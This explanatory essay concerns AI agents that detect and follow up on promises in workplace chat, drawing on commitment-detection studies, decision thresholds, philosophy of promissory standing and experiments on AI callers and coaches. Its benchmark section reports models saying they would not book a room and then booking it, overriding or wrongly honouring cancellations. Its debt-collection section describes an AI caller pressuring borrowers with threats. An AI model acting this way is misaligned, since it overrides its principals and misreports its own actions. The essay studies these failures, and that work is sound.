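The findings still fit Maya's remark about lunch fairly well. Isaacs and Clark open with almost the same exchange, in which one person says "Let's do lunch sometime" and the other answers "Yes, let's". The answer may only continue the pretence, though a literal reader would take it as accepting an offer. If Tom had replied "Thursday?" and Maya had named a café, the remark would have become a plan, so an agent should wait for the next few messages before it stores anything.

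Tentative wording alone doesn't make an invitation insincere. *Equivocal invitations (in English)* (Drew, 2018) examined invitations in British and American telephone calls. Their equivocation is a kind of caution about asking, not pretence.

These signals also vary between cultures. In taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, people insist as part of the ritual, whereas in the American examples, repeating an invitation suggested that the speaker meant it. *We Politely Insist* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on taarof, includes shopkeepers who insist that a customer needn't pay and lenders who insist that a borrower could have kept something longer. An agent that had learned only the American pattern would grow more certain that the shopkeeper meant it each time he refused the money. CARLA, a language centre at the University of Minnesota, also teaches that people may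 repeat an invitation several times whether or not they mean it, and that the expected sequence varies by language.

### How software detects commitments

In *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email*, Azarbonyad, Sim and White (2019) at Microsoft trained models on examples to find sentences such as "I'll send the report by end of day". They counted a sentence as a commitment if the sender promised something that could go on the sender's own to-do list or might deserve a reminder. That definition suits a personal assistant better than an agent that tells other people what the sender owes them.

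The models worked reliably on email from the collection they were trained on but did worse on email from a different one. Techniques for adapting a model to new data reduced this drop. Presumably the models had partly learned how one group of people wrote to each other, and a team channel full of private jokes would be a harder test.

Developers can now give a language model written rules instead. Tang and colleagues wrote such rules to study "empty commitments", which are promises that an AI agent cannot keep. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it makes an empty commitment when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow". The study covers only promises made by AI agents, so its error rates don't carry over directly to Maya and Tom, but its way of sorting remarks is useful.

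Their detector counts "I'll get back to you with the results" as a commitment even though it has no date. It also detects offers such as "Want me to draft the reminder text?" and conditional promises such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", but the researchers report these separately. It leaves out statements of ability ("I can help you set reminders"), suggestions to the user, polite closings ("Feel free to ask anytime") and promises in text that the agent writes for somebody else. If Maya pastes a draft email into the channel for comments, the promises in it aren't yet promises to anyone.

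The rules don't cover "I'll try", jokes or ostensible offers, perhaps because a chatbot rarely has to be polite about social plans. A developer who adapted the rules for human conversation would have to add all three.

Two people checked the detector against 300 replies. It was right about 94 per cent of the replies it flagged (its precision) and found 69 per cent of the replies that contained a commitment (its recall). It did much worse on an older set of everyday dialogues, where it found only 20 per cent of the utterances labelled as commitments. But those labels also covered accepting or declining an offer, which the detector's rules leave out. An error rate for commitment detection therefore means little without the definition of commitment used.

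### Wrong owners and old deadlines

Even when software correctly identifies a task, it may assign it to the wrong person. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues at Otter.ai, which makes meeting software, tested this on 238 simulated meetings in *OSynth* (2026). With only the audio, a system using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.485 out of 1 for naming the right owner of each action item, with partial credit possible for incomplete names. The score rose to 0.690 when the system also had earlier meetings, voice samples, lists of names, emails and slides. In one example, it invented a "Bevan", then a "Devin", and found the real Devon Ashby only with the full set of material.

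A similar system using Google's Gemini models went from 0.069 to 0.630 under a stricter rule that required an exact match. So even with plenty of context, both systems got roughly a third of the owners wrong. Newer models may do better, and Porada and colleagues don't claim the figures would be the same for real recordings. The problem should also be smaller in a team channel, where each message shows its author's name. After a meeting, though, an agent could remind a colleague about something Maya promised.

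Software can also be better at finding tasks than at classifying them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 0.895 for finding follow-up actions in hospital discharge notes, on a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored only 0.570 for sorting them into seven categories, while an older type of model trained for the job scored 0.668. Discharge notes are very different from office chat, but an agent that follows up on promises has a similar sorting problem, since it has to separate promises from offers, forecasts and attempts.

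Later messages can change a person's obligations. *WildClawBench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must go through a person's Slack messages and list everything they need to do. The agent gets credit for revised deadlines, not the original ones, and it must not list newsletters or vendor spam as tasks.

An example in *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) comes closer to an agent that enforces promises. Nine people are planning a trip in a group chat. They plan to meet at 7:30 a.m. on May 1, and one member sets a rule that anyone who doesn't show up pays the group ¥500. Another asks the agent to remind the no-shows to pay. About 400 messages later, the group moves the departure to April 30. In the benchmark, an answer that still uses May 1 loses points. In a real group, an agent with the old date might ask all nine people to pay ¥500 for missing the May 1 meeting, even though they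 had left on April 30 as agreed.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

A promise detector can seem accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if real promises are rare. Suppose a team makes 400 remarks about the future in a week, and 20 of them are real promises. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the promises and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other remarks will flag 18 promises and 19 remarks that aren't promises.

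It will then flag 18 of the 20 promises and 19 of the other 380 remarks, so slightly more than half of its 37 flags will be wrong. Its maker could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 95 per cent, because it will have classified 379 of the 400 remarks correctly.

Catching more promises would hardly help. A detector that found all 20 but still flagged 5 per cent of the other remarks would be right about 20 of its 39 flags. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the other remarks instead of 5 per cent would help much more, because only about 4 of 22 flags would then be wrong. The original detector's flags would also be more reliable in a project meeting where 100 of the 400 remarks were promises, since 90 would be correct and 15 false.

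Tang and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved from test replies to real conversations. They had drawn half of their 300 test replies from those their software had already flagged. They then searched about 49,000 replies in chat logs from 2023 and 2024, where users seldom asked for anything to happen later. People checked 49 of the empty commitments the software found there and confirmed only seven. This was partly because real cases were rare. The logs also contained many lookalikes, such as promises in stories and emails that users had asked the chatbot to write, and an office channel has many lookalikes too.

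### How sure an agent needs to be

How much certainty an agent needs depends on what it is about to do. Let p be the probability that the speaker meant a promise, B the benefit of acting if she did, and C the cost of acting if she didn't. Acting brings the benefit B with probability p and the cost C with probability 1 − p, so its average value is:

pB − (1 − p)C

If doing nothing has a value of zero, the agent should act only when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging this gives the rule:

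p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that following up on a real promise has a benefit of 4, and that p is the probability that Maya made one. If she didn't, a private question would irritate her briefly, a harm that might count as 1, so the agent should ask only when p is above 0.2. A mistaken report to her manager might count as 16, so the agent should report her only when p is above 0.8. The numbers are invented, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

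In the example of the 37 flags, p is about 0.49 for each flag if the agent knows nothing else about it. Asking about all of them privately would bring a benefit of 72 and a harm of 19. Reporting them all to a manager would bring the same benefit but a harm of 304. The same detector could therefore be good enough for asking private questions but harmful if used for reports to a manager.

The clearest of Maya's three remarks is the one telling Tom he would have the figures by noon. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that she meant it as a promise. That is enough for a private question, but a report is right only if Tom also doesn't have the figures, and Maya may have read them to him over the phone. If the probability that he doesn't have them is 0.85, and the two uncertainties are independent, the report has only about a 0.77 chance of being right, so even this remark falls just under the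 threshold for a report.

She almost certainly promised to try to look at the draft, but the probability that she promised to finish it this week might be 0.3. The agent could ask her privately how it is going, but it shouldn't tell anyone that she is late. The probability that she committed to lunch might be 0.05, which is too low to justify even asking her about it.

The rule works only if its numbers are accurate. A language model may give a remark a confidence score of 0.8, but that score is usable as p only if about 80 per cent of remarks with the same score turn out to be promises. Developers have to check this against people's own judgments, preferably in the kind of conversation where the agent will work. It also matters whose harm counts. Tom and the employer get most of the benefit of a report, while Maya suffers most of the harm from a mistaken one. An employer that counted her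 embarrassment as 1 instead of 16 could use the same formula to justify reporting her at a probability of 0.21.

### Asking the speaker to confirm

An agent that isn't sure what Maya meant can ask her. An honest answer solves most of the problem before anybody acts on a mistake. Asking also lets her correct the deadline while Tom still has time to change his plans.

The same arithmetic can show when asking is worthwhile. Suppose asking Maya to confirm a promise subtracts 1 whatever she answers, and the agent reports a missed promise only if she has confirmed it. With the earlier values, this policy has an expected value of 4p − 1, which is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.25 and better than reporting without asking when p is below about 0.94. It therefore nearly always makes sense to ask before a report. It makes little sense to ask before a private reminder, because the question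 would bother her as much as the reminder.

One objection is that constantly asking people to confirm what they meant makes ordinary talk formal. In the example, the team would get 37 questions a week, 19 of them about promises nobody had made. The twentieth such question will probably annoy people more than the first, so a fixed penalty of 1 per question is too low for an agent that asks often.

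Asking people whether they are committed can also change what they commit to. If the agent asks Maya, "Do you commit to reviewing Tom's draft by Friday?", she has to either promise more than she meant by "I'll try" or put a refusal on record. Owens's reluctant driver would probably say no if asked this way, and an agent that took the answer literally might then tell the passenger to find another way home.

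Ostensible offers are even harder to clarify, because there may be no honest answer to whether the speaker means them. According to Isaacs and Clark, Ross would have had trouble answering if Cathy had asked whether he really meant his invitation. "Yes" would have been a lie, but "no" wouldn't have been true either, since he would have liked her to come if the evening had been different. An agent that demanded a yes or no would force them to say what they had managed to leave unsaid. It also couldn't trust the reply, because someone who has just made a polite offer will probably say yes.

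These objections rest on how promises and politeness work rather than on measurements of teams that use such agents. They are still strong enough to rule out a confirmation box after every sentence that begins with "I'll". They are much weaker against having the agent ask a private question before it tells a third person about a failure, when a mistake would be serious and the question is rare.

For reminders, the agent could ask Maya whether she wants one, without asking her to confirm what she promised. If it asks, "Would a reminder about the budget figures be useful at eleven?", she can accept or decline without making a new promise or withdrawing the old one. The agent should ask her rather than Tom, even if it works for him, and shouldn't treat silence as a yes. It needn't ask about lunch, because either of them can suggest a day if they want to go.

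## Who may demand that a promise be kept, and who may cancel it

Suppose nobody doubts that Maya promised Tom the budget figures by noon, since twelve colleagues and the agent saw her message. At ten past twelve, Tom can insist on the figures or tell Maya not to bother. A colleague who read the same message can point out that noon has passed, but she can't demand the figures or release Maya from the promise.

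Because Maya promised the figures to Tom, he is entitled to demand them or cancel the promise. Philosophers call this position standing. Overhearing a promise doesn't give standing to a person or to software.

### What only the promisee can do

Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, separates individual authority from representative authority. If Maya has promised Tom some figures, Tom has individual authority over her. He can choose to insist on the figures, release her, expect an apology or forgive her. Everyone else has only representative authority, which allows any member of a moral community to blame a person who does wrong without an excuse. A colleague may think badly of Maya for letting Tom down, but can't forgive her on Tom's behalf.

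Darwall compares this with the law. When someone breaks a contract, the injured party decides whether to sue, and the state generally can't sue for them. When someone commits a crime, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, even if the victim wants to drop the matter. An agent that reports every missed promise to a manager treats broken promises like crimes, because it sends the report whether or not Tom minds.

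A private reminder is much milder, but its wording can turn it into a demand. *Rights and Demands* (Gilbert, 2025) treats Maya's duty to Tom and Tom's standing to demand the figures as the same relation. In Gilbert's view, making and accepting a promise creates a joint commitment, so each person can hold the other to it. She also agrees with the philosopher John Skorupski that "demanding is already a form of enforcement". If the agent writes "It's noon, and you mentioned the budget figures", it only gives Maya information, as any colleague could. Writing "You still owe Tom the budget figures" would press her on Tom's behalf, and the agent should have his permission to do that.

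Not every community restricts demands in this way. In his review of Gilbert's 2018 book *Rights and Demands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gopal Sreenivasan recalls that strangers in a German park used to correct his mother on how she was raising her toddlers. They thought they had standing to demand that she do her duty, but presumably didn't think she owed it to them. This is a good objection to Gilbert's claim that standing to demand something always goes with being owed it. A team could similarly agree that anyone, including the agent, may chase anyone else about a promise. But this would extend only the right to demand, so Maya would still owe the figures to Tom, and her other colleagues couldn't release her.

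Owens gives another reason for leaving the demand to Tom. If, as Owens thinks, promises exist to let the promisee decide whether the promisor has to act, an agent that chases Maya automatically has made that decision for Tom. Such agents might get more promises kept, but promisees would lose some of that control. Tom can avoid this by telling the agent to chase Maya if nothing has arrived by noon, since the demand is then his own.

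### Creating, transferring and ending a promise

Computer scientists worked out a formal version of these relations in the 1990s. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, describes a commitment as having a debtor, a creditor, a context group whose rules apply, and a condition that the debtor must bring about. The debtor is the promisor and the creditor is the promisee. Maya's remark becomes:

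C(Maya, Tom, the team, Tom has the figures by noon)

Later versions write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The antecedent is a condition that must hold first, such as legal signing off on Maya's contract, and the consequent is what Maya, the debtor, then owes.

Singh defines six operations on a commitment:

| Operation | Who can perform it | What it looks like for the budget figures |
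|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | Maya tells Tom she'll send them by noon |
| Discharge | The debtor | Maya gets the figures to him |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | Maya tells Tom at eleven that she can't do it |
| Release | The creditor or the group | Tom says he no longer needs them |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Priya takes over the job from Maya |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | Tom hands his meeting, and the promise, to Lena |

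A promise is discharged when what was promised happens, regardless of what anyone believes or what the agent has recorded. If Maya delegates her promise to Priya, the agent should remind Priya. But according to Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, the original debtor remains ultimately responsible, so Tom can still turn to Maya if Priya forgets. If Tom assigns the promise to Lena, Lena becomes the one who can release Maya. A task list with only an owner and a date can't represent that change because it doesn't record whom the promise was made to.

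Cancelling and releasing both take an item off the list, but they are morally different. If Tom releases Maya from a promise, she has done nothing wrong. If she cancels it, she has backed out, and Tom may have a complaint even if she warned him. Tom can also refuse a promise when Maya makes it, for instance by answering "No need, whenever you get to it", and then there is nothing to release her from.

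People can release themselves from some everyday obligations. In *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, Molina (2023) compares a promise to a lock with one key, which the promisee holds. He argues that other obligations have a second key, held by the person who is bound. In his example, Paula and John agree to be sexually faithful. John can blame Paula if she breaks the agreement, but she can end it at any time by telling him. Critics reply that her announcement only gives John a very strong reason to release her. Molina answers that Paula thinks of herself as ending the obligation, not as asking John to end it.

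Either party can probably cancel many casual promises at work, too. If Maya says she'll take notes at the Tuesday meetings, she can presumably stop after a few months by telling the team, and an agent should accept her word. It can't assume the same about the budget figures, because Tom needs them to prepare for a one o'clock meeting.

### What agents did when the wrong person cancelled

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models take account of standing. It simulates a company chat in which a shared assistant has promised to do something for a colleague. In one script, Alice asks for a meeting room called Maple, and the assistant promises to book it once the agenda is final. Later, somebody tries to cancel the booking.

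That person may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Some cancel outright, while others only hint, report that Alice has changed her mind, or say that the booking is impossible. In another version, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead. Combining 15 such situations with two policy settings, two waiting times, eight tasks and three sets of wording produced 1,440 scripted episodes. Two of the tasks were used for tuning, and the reported results cover six models on the remaining 1,080 episodes.

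The study measured two errors. An unauthorised release is dropping a promise because someone without the standing to cancel it said to. An override is carrying out a promise after someone with that standing has cancelled it. Both measures are needed, because a model could avoid every unauthorised release by never dropping a promise, and every override by always obeying a cancellation.

Without a written policy, Qwen3.8-27B, one of the larger models, dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs after an ordinary colleague cancelled it directly, and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83 per cent. Some of this was forgetting, because Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled. gpt-6.1-sol dropped 17 per cent of such promises, all in one task where the script left out the text of an announcement the model was supposed to post.

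The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. In 69 per cent of runs, it carried out the promise after the person who had asked for it directly cancelled it. In one transcript it replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and then booked the room a few messages later. When allowed to reason at length before answering, the model ignored cancellations roughly half as often, but it also became more likely to drop promises on the word of people who had no right to cancel them.

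When a colleague revived a request that the requester had cancelled, five of the six models usually obeyed the colleague (in 67 to 100 per cent of runs), while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8 per cent. Rank still affected gpt-6.1-sol. It checked with the requester in 89 per cent of runs when an ordinary colleague reported that she had changed her mind, but never when her manager reported it.

### What a policy and a ledger repaired

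Wei and colleagues then gave the assistant a one-paragraph policy under which only the person who made a request, or someone that person had named, could cancel it. Managers had no automatic right to do so, and the assistant had to check with the requester if anyone else tried. When a colleague directly cancelled a request, Qwen3.8-27B kept the promise in 75 per cent of runs, up from 11, and gpt-6.1-sol in 83 per cent, up from 17. The policy didn't help Qwen3.5-9B keep track of cancellations, and the model still carried out 75 per cent of the promises that the requester had directly cancelled.

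Five of the models also received a ledger, in which the assistant recorded each promise, the person it was made to, its current status and who had last changed it. gpt-6.1-sol was left out because it hadn't made the override error. With the ledger alone, Qwen3.5-9B overrode 6 per cent of releases by the requester or her delegate, down from 67 per cent. But without a policy, the models recorded cancellations by people without standing as valid releases in 42 to 85 per cent of the relevant runs.

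The ledger and the policy worked best together. This table gives the percentage of runs that each model handled correctly. In some episodes, handling the run correctly included telling the requester why the assistant had dropped her request.

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
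| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 29 | 49 | 43 | 83 |

Only gpt-6-luna's gain from adding the ledger to the policy was large enough to rule out chance with much confidence. Even with both the policy and the ledger, the two smallest models got fewer than half the runs right.

Another test showed that a promise list can increase overrides if it doesn't record releases. The researchers showed the assistant a record of each open promise and whom it was to, but never updated it after a release, so it still listed a commitment to Alice as open after she had cancelled it. Gemma-4-12B's overrides rose from 53 to 74 per cent. Adding a line that showed the release brought the rate down to 32 per cent.

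### How far this applies to promises between people

The experiment tested only promises that the assistant itself had made. Between Maya and Tom, the assistant only keeps the record, so the same mistakes have different results. If it wrongly deletes Maya's promise of the budget figures, Tom loses a reminder, but Maya still owes him the figures and may well remember. If it misses Tom's release, it presses her for something she no longer owes. Missing a release is therefore probably the more serious error for an agent that enforces promises.

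Both weaknesses probably carry over, because the agent must also notice a cancellation, check who made it and still act on it several messages later. The exact percentages don't carry over, because the conversations were scripted and the requester answered truthfully whenever the assistant asked. Each episode also had one clearly worded promise, so the models never had to decide whether a remark was a promise.

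The real task is harder in one respect, because Tom might release Maya in the corridor. In testing, valid releases always appeared in the chat or were revealed if the assistant asked. Even gpt-6.1-sol, which never overrode a release in the main test, would have no evidence of Tom's release unless it asked him.

The experiment also couldn't test what happens when the promisor asks to cancel, because the assistant was always the promisor. Maya might tell the agent, "Take the budget figures off my list." A model that obeys whoever spoke last would let her cancel her own promise without Tom hearing about it. The agent can reasonably stop reminding her, but it shouldn't record a release until Tom agrees.

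### When an employer wants the promise kept

Suppose Tom releases Maya from her promise, but their manager still wants her to send the figures. The manager can assign this as part of her job, which creates a new obligation to the employer that the agent should record separately. If the agent leaves the old entry open instead and Maya is slow to send the figures, she will seem to have broken a promise to Tom rather than delayed a task from her manager.

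It is harder to say whether the manager can cancel the promise while Tom still wants the figures. Singh's model allows it in principle, because the context group can release a debtor and serves as a "court of appeals" when debtor and creditor disagree. Darwall leaves release to the promisee. Wei and colleagues didn't score direct cancellations or hints by managers when there was no policy, because they thought there was no single right answer.

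For work done in office hours, the employer has a fairly strong case. Maya couldn't promise Tom time that her manager was entitled to use for something else, and Tom presumably knew that. If the manager gives her an urgent job at ten, she has a good reason to miss the noon deadline, although she should still warn Tom. The argument doesn't apply to private favours. If Maya has promised to drive Tom to the airport on Saturday, their manager has no standing to cancel the promise or demand that she keep it, even if she made it in the company's chat.

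### When the promisee has stopped caring

At ten o'clock, Tom finds the figures in an old report and forgets to tell Maya, so she may spend two hours on figures that nobody will read. He no longer wants anything from her, but he hasn't released her from her promise. On Darwall's account, powers such as consent and release work only when one person addresses another, so Tom can't release Maya just by privately losing interest.

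As Singh remarks, a creditor who doesn't want a commitment can easily release it, but Tom has to think of it first. An agent can help by asking him whether he still needs the figures before it presses Maya for them. If he says no, it should tell her straight away. If he doesn't answer, it shouldn't treat his silence as a release, but it shouldn't chase Maya in his name either.

Sometimes even this question is unwelcome. Tom may prefer to let the matter drop without saying that he doesn't need Maya's work. The daughter who accepted her mother's offer of a sewing machine to be polite probably wouldn't want software to ask if she still wanted it. For small favours, an agent does less harm by letting the entry expire than by asking.

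### Promises to oneself

Maya tells her assistant that she will run every morning. If this is a promise, she is both promisor and promisee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, this looks paradoxical because owing something to yourself seems to imply that you can also release yourself. Rosati's *The Importance of Self-Promises* describes the critics' conclusion that a person who can release herself at will was never bound.

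One reply draws on Molina's two keys. Paula can end her agreement with John whenever she likes, but it binds her until she does. Similarly, Maya hasn't released herself just by sleeping through her alarm. The reply is weaker for a promise to oneself, because Paula has to tell John, whereas Maya can decide in bed that today doesn't count. An assistant could add that step by keeping the plan open until she tells it she is giving up. This would help her distinguish a lapse from a change of mind, but she would still owe the run to herself, not to the assistant.

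A user might also tell her AI agent, "Don't let me off, whatever I say later." Owens considers a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes again, even if he later begs for them. Owens thinks most people would find it hard to say whether the tobacconist wrongs the smoker by giving in, because it is unclear whether to respect his earlier decision to quit or his present wish to smoke. Owens adds that the law doesn't generally enforce such promises.

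The assistant's case is easier than the tobacconist's because the assistant has only the authority over Maya's mornings that she gives it. It may remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she is sure, but if she says yes, it should stop. If she wants a penalty for quitting, she can stake money on the runs in advance.

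## Whether people feel bound by promises to a machine

Maya would probably get up for a morning run if she had promised to go with Tom, but she might stay in bed if she had told only her AI assistant. The assistant can send her the same reminder either way, but she may find it much easier to ignore when no one is waiting for her. How much easier depends partly on why people keep promises to each other. Economists have tested two explanations, which have different implications for machines.

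### Why people keep promises to each other

One explanation is guilt. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game in anonymous pairs. The first player could trust the second or stay out, in which case each got $5. If trusted, the second player chose between a selfish option that paid them $14 and a generous one that paid them $10, the same choice as in Ederer and Stremitzer's later game. In some sessions, the second player could send their partner a written message before the game.

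The theory is that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Suppose the second player believes that her partner puts the chance of a generous choice at τ. A generous choice is worth $10 to him on average, so he expects about 10τ dollars, and he gets nothing if she keeps the money. If γ measures how much his disappointment bothers her, keeping the money is worth 14 − 10γτ to her. She will be generous when:

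14 − 10γτ < 10

This is the same as γτ > 0.4. A player with a γ of 0.5 would keep the money if she thought her partner put the chance of her being generous at 60 per cent, but not if she thought he put it at 90 per cent. On this account, a promise works by raising the other person's expectations.

The results fitted the theory. Players who thought their partners expected more of them were more often generous, and messages raised both those expectations and the players' generosity. But generous people may assume that others can tell they are generous, in which case their plans shape their beliefs about their partners' expectations rather than the other way around. The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of the promise from that of the expectation, because one always came with the other.

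Vanberg (2008) separated them in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* In Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs before they knew which of them would make the same choice, now in euros. About 79 per cent of the messages contained a promise or a statement of intent to be generous. The computer then gave a new partner to half of the players who had to make the choice. These players knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the new partner didn't know there had been a switch, so someone who had received a promise expected just as much from a stranger as from the person who had made it.

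Players who had made a promise and kept their original partner were generous 73 per cent of the time. Those who had made a promise but were now paired with someone who had received a promise from another player were generous 54 per cent of the time, about as often as players who had promised nothing. Both groups that had made promises gave similar estimates of what their partners expected. So the players mostly cared about keeping their own promise to the person they had made it to, and another player's promise had almost no effect on them.

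This is useful evidence about casual promises, because Vanberg counted plain statements of intent as well as explicit promises. It also suggests that a promise may bind people less when they take it over from someone else. If Priya takes over the budget figures from Maya, she may feel less bound than Maya did unless she tells Tom herself that she'll send them. But the players were anonymous strangers with a few euros at stake, and colleagues who see each other every day have other reasons to be reliable.

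If people keep promises to avoid guilt, a promise to software should be weak, because software loses nothing when Maya stays in bed. To feel guilty, she would have to at least half believe that it could be disappointed. If people keep promises because they care about their word as such, a promise to a machine might bind them more, but only if they regard the machine as something they can give their word to, which neither experiment tested.

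### What an AI coach adds

A machine might still make people feel accountable, meaning that they expect to have to justify their conduct. Maya could feel this way simply because she thinks her assistant will ask about what she did, even if she doesn't think she could wrong it.

In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock traced accountability to people's awareness of an audience that may judge them. Whether an audience improves people's judgment depends on the conditions. It helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience has a legitimate reason to ask and cares more about how they decided than about the result. An agent that asks Maya only whether the figures have gone out is asking about the result, and she may doubt that it has any business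 asking. But the review was about judgments and decisions, so it applies only loosely to keeping promises.

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested whether a chatbot could make people feel accountable for their goals. They randomly divided 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States into three groups and asked them to set three career goals for the coming month. One group spent about 22 minutes talking to "Leon", a career coach that ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet. The second group answered written questions on much the same topics, and the third only typed in their goals.

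About two weeks later, participants rated their own progress from 1 to 7. The average was 3.45 with the AI coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The difference between the coach and no support was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33, p = 0.016). The difference between the coach and the questionnaire was tiny (d = 0.08) and could easily be due to chance.

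The groups differed more in accountability. Right after setting their goals, participants rated statements such as "the goal-setting system will hold me accountable for reaching my goal." Leon's group scored higher than both the questionnaire group (d = 0.43) and the group with no support (d = 0.68). People therefore felt more accountable after talking to a chatbot than after filling in a form, but the feeling was not strong. The average across all three groups was 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and it fell to 3.1 two weeks later.

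It is less clear that feeling accountable helped them make progress. Schimpf and colleagues estimate that it raised progress by 0.15 points in Leon's group compared with the questionnaire group. But they randomised only who got the coach, so a keen participant might both have felt more accountable and made more progress. Progress clearly differed only between the coach group and the group with no support, and in that comparison they found no significant effect through accountability. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title.

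Leon also changed the goals people set. Its users' goals were much more specific, and 40 per cent of those goals weren't about careers, compared with 11 to 13 per cent in the other groups. Leon's users may have reported more progress because their goals were clearer or mattered more to them.

Dropout makes the comparison with the questionnaire harder to interpret. The analysis covers only 323 of the 517 people. In the questionnaire group, 53 left during the first session, when the app required them to spend at least 20 minutes on the questions. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it was. Participants also reported their own progress, and two weeks is too short to tell whether people would still feel accountable to a chatbot after the novelty wore off.

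The trial has two larger gaps as evidence about agents that follow up on promises. It had no human coach, so it can't show whether a person would have made people feel more accountable. The participants also set goals for themselves rather than making promises to someone who needed something from them. In that respect, Leon's users resemble Maya with her morning run more than Maya with Tom's budget figures.

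### Promises to repay a debt

Debt collection allows a direct comparison between machines and people, with records of what borrowers actually paid. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large online lender in China whose human and AI callers both tried to get late borrowers to promise to pay.

Borrowers could easily tell from the AI caller's synthetic voice that it was a machine. It told them how much they owed and asked them to pay within two hours. If they agreed, it said it had recorded their agreement and might ask them to confirm. If they wanted more time, it pressed for payment by the end of the day. It also warned them about their credit records and further calls, and sometimes about contacting their emergency contacts. It recorded promises, reminded people of them and threatened consequences, much as a strict enforcement agent might.

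The first comparison relies on the lender's rule for small debts. The lender permanently assigned AI callers to almost all borrowers with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining. It passed larger debts to human callers by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 301, so any sudden difference in repayment at the cut-off should come from the type of caller.

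After 30 days, the lender had recovered about 73 per cent of the overdue amount from borrowers just below the cut-off and 82 per cent from those just above it, after discounting later payments. A year later, the gap was still about 5 percentage points. Most borrowers just above the cut-off had also started with an AI caller, so this comparison mainly shows what happened when a person took over.

The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts, with more than 147,000 cases. It randomly selected a tenth of the borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Half of them got calls only from people. The other half got calls from AI from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and from people after that.

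By day 5, the human callers had collected 51 per cent of the overdue amount and the AI callers 39 per cent. When people took over the AI cases, the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to about 2 by day 10 and less than 1 by day 30, then hardly changed for the rest of the year.

To see what happened in the conversations, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered on the first day of calling. These are the averages before any adjustment for the time of day:

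| First answered call | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower promised to repay | 44.2% | 65.0% |
| Repaid the same day, after promising | 34.4% | 53.9% |
| Repaid the same day, without promising | 21.7% | 27.9% |
| Repaid the same day, all borrowers | 27.3% | 44.8% |

Fewer borrowers promised to pay when the caller was an AI than when it was a human, and those who promised an AI were less likely to pay that day. A promise to an AI also made less difference. After adjusting for when the calls took place, borrowers who promised an AI were 13 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to one and promised nothing, compared with a difference of 25 points for human callers.

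The lower repayment rate after a promise matters more than the smaller number of promises. If the AI callers had obtained as many promises as the human callers, with the repayment rates in the table unchanged, total same-day repayment would have risen by less than 3 points. If borrowers had repaid as often after promising an AI as after promising a person, the total would have risen by almost 9 points, about half of the gap. This arithmetic is rough because a caller who persuades more people to promise will also get promises from people less likely to pay.

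### Whether the promises themselves were weaker

AI callers counted only promises to pay that day, while human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day. This difference could explain some of the extra promises made to people, but not why borrowers kept more of them. If anything, it should lower the share of promises to human callers recorded as kept, because a borrower who promised to pay the next day and did so wouldn't be counted in the same-day figures as having paid.

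The AI also recorded some promises that borrowers hadn't made, which could make borrowers seem to break more promises than they did. A research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise and found one in only 84 of them. If the other 16 per cent paid as often as people who had promised nothing, the repayment rate for real promises to an AI would be about 37 per cent, still far below 54 per cent.

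A bigger problem is that human callers followed up faster. When calling again on the day of a promise, they typically waited about an hour and a half, while the AI callers waited more than three and a half. Some borrowers may have kept their word to a person simply because that person called back. To check this, Choi and colleagues compared human callers who worked at different speeds. Even taking some statistically weak estimates at face value, they found that the timing of calls explained only about 3 of the roughly 9 points by which the AI callers trailed on the first day.

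The human callers were also better at conversation. Their calls lasted 47 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the AI, although borrowers were about equally likely to end either kind of call within ten seconds. A person can answer an unusual question or suggest a way to find the money, while the AI sorted every reply into one of seven categories. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference came from a weaker sense of obligation rather than a worse phone call. Choi and colleagues present the weaker obligation as a likely but unproven contributor.

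In one respect, though, the comparison is closer to Maya and Tom's case than it looks. Whether a person or a machine called made a difference, even though the borrowers owed the same debt to the same lender either way.

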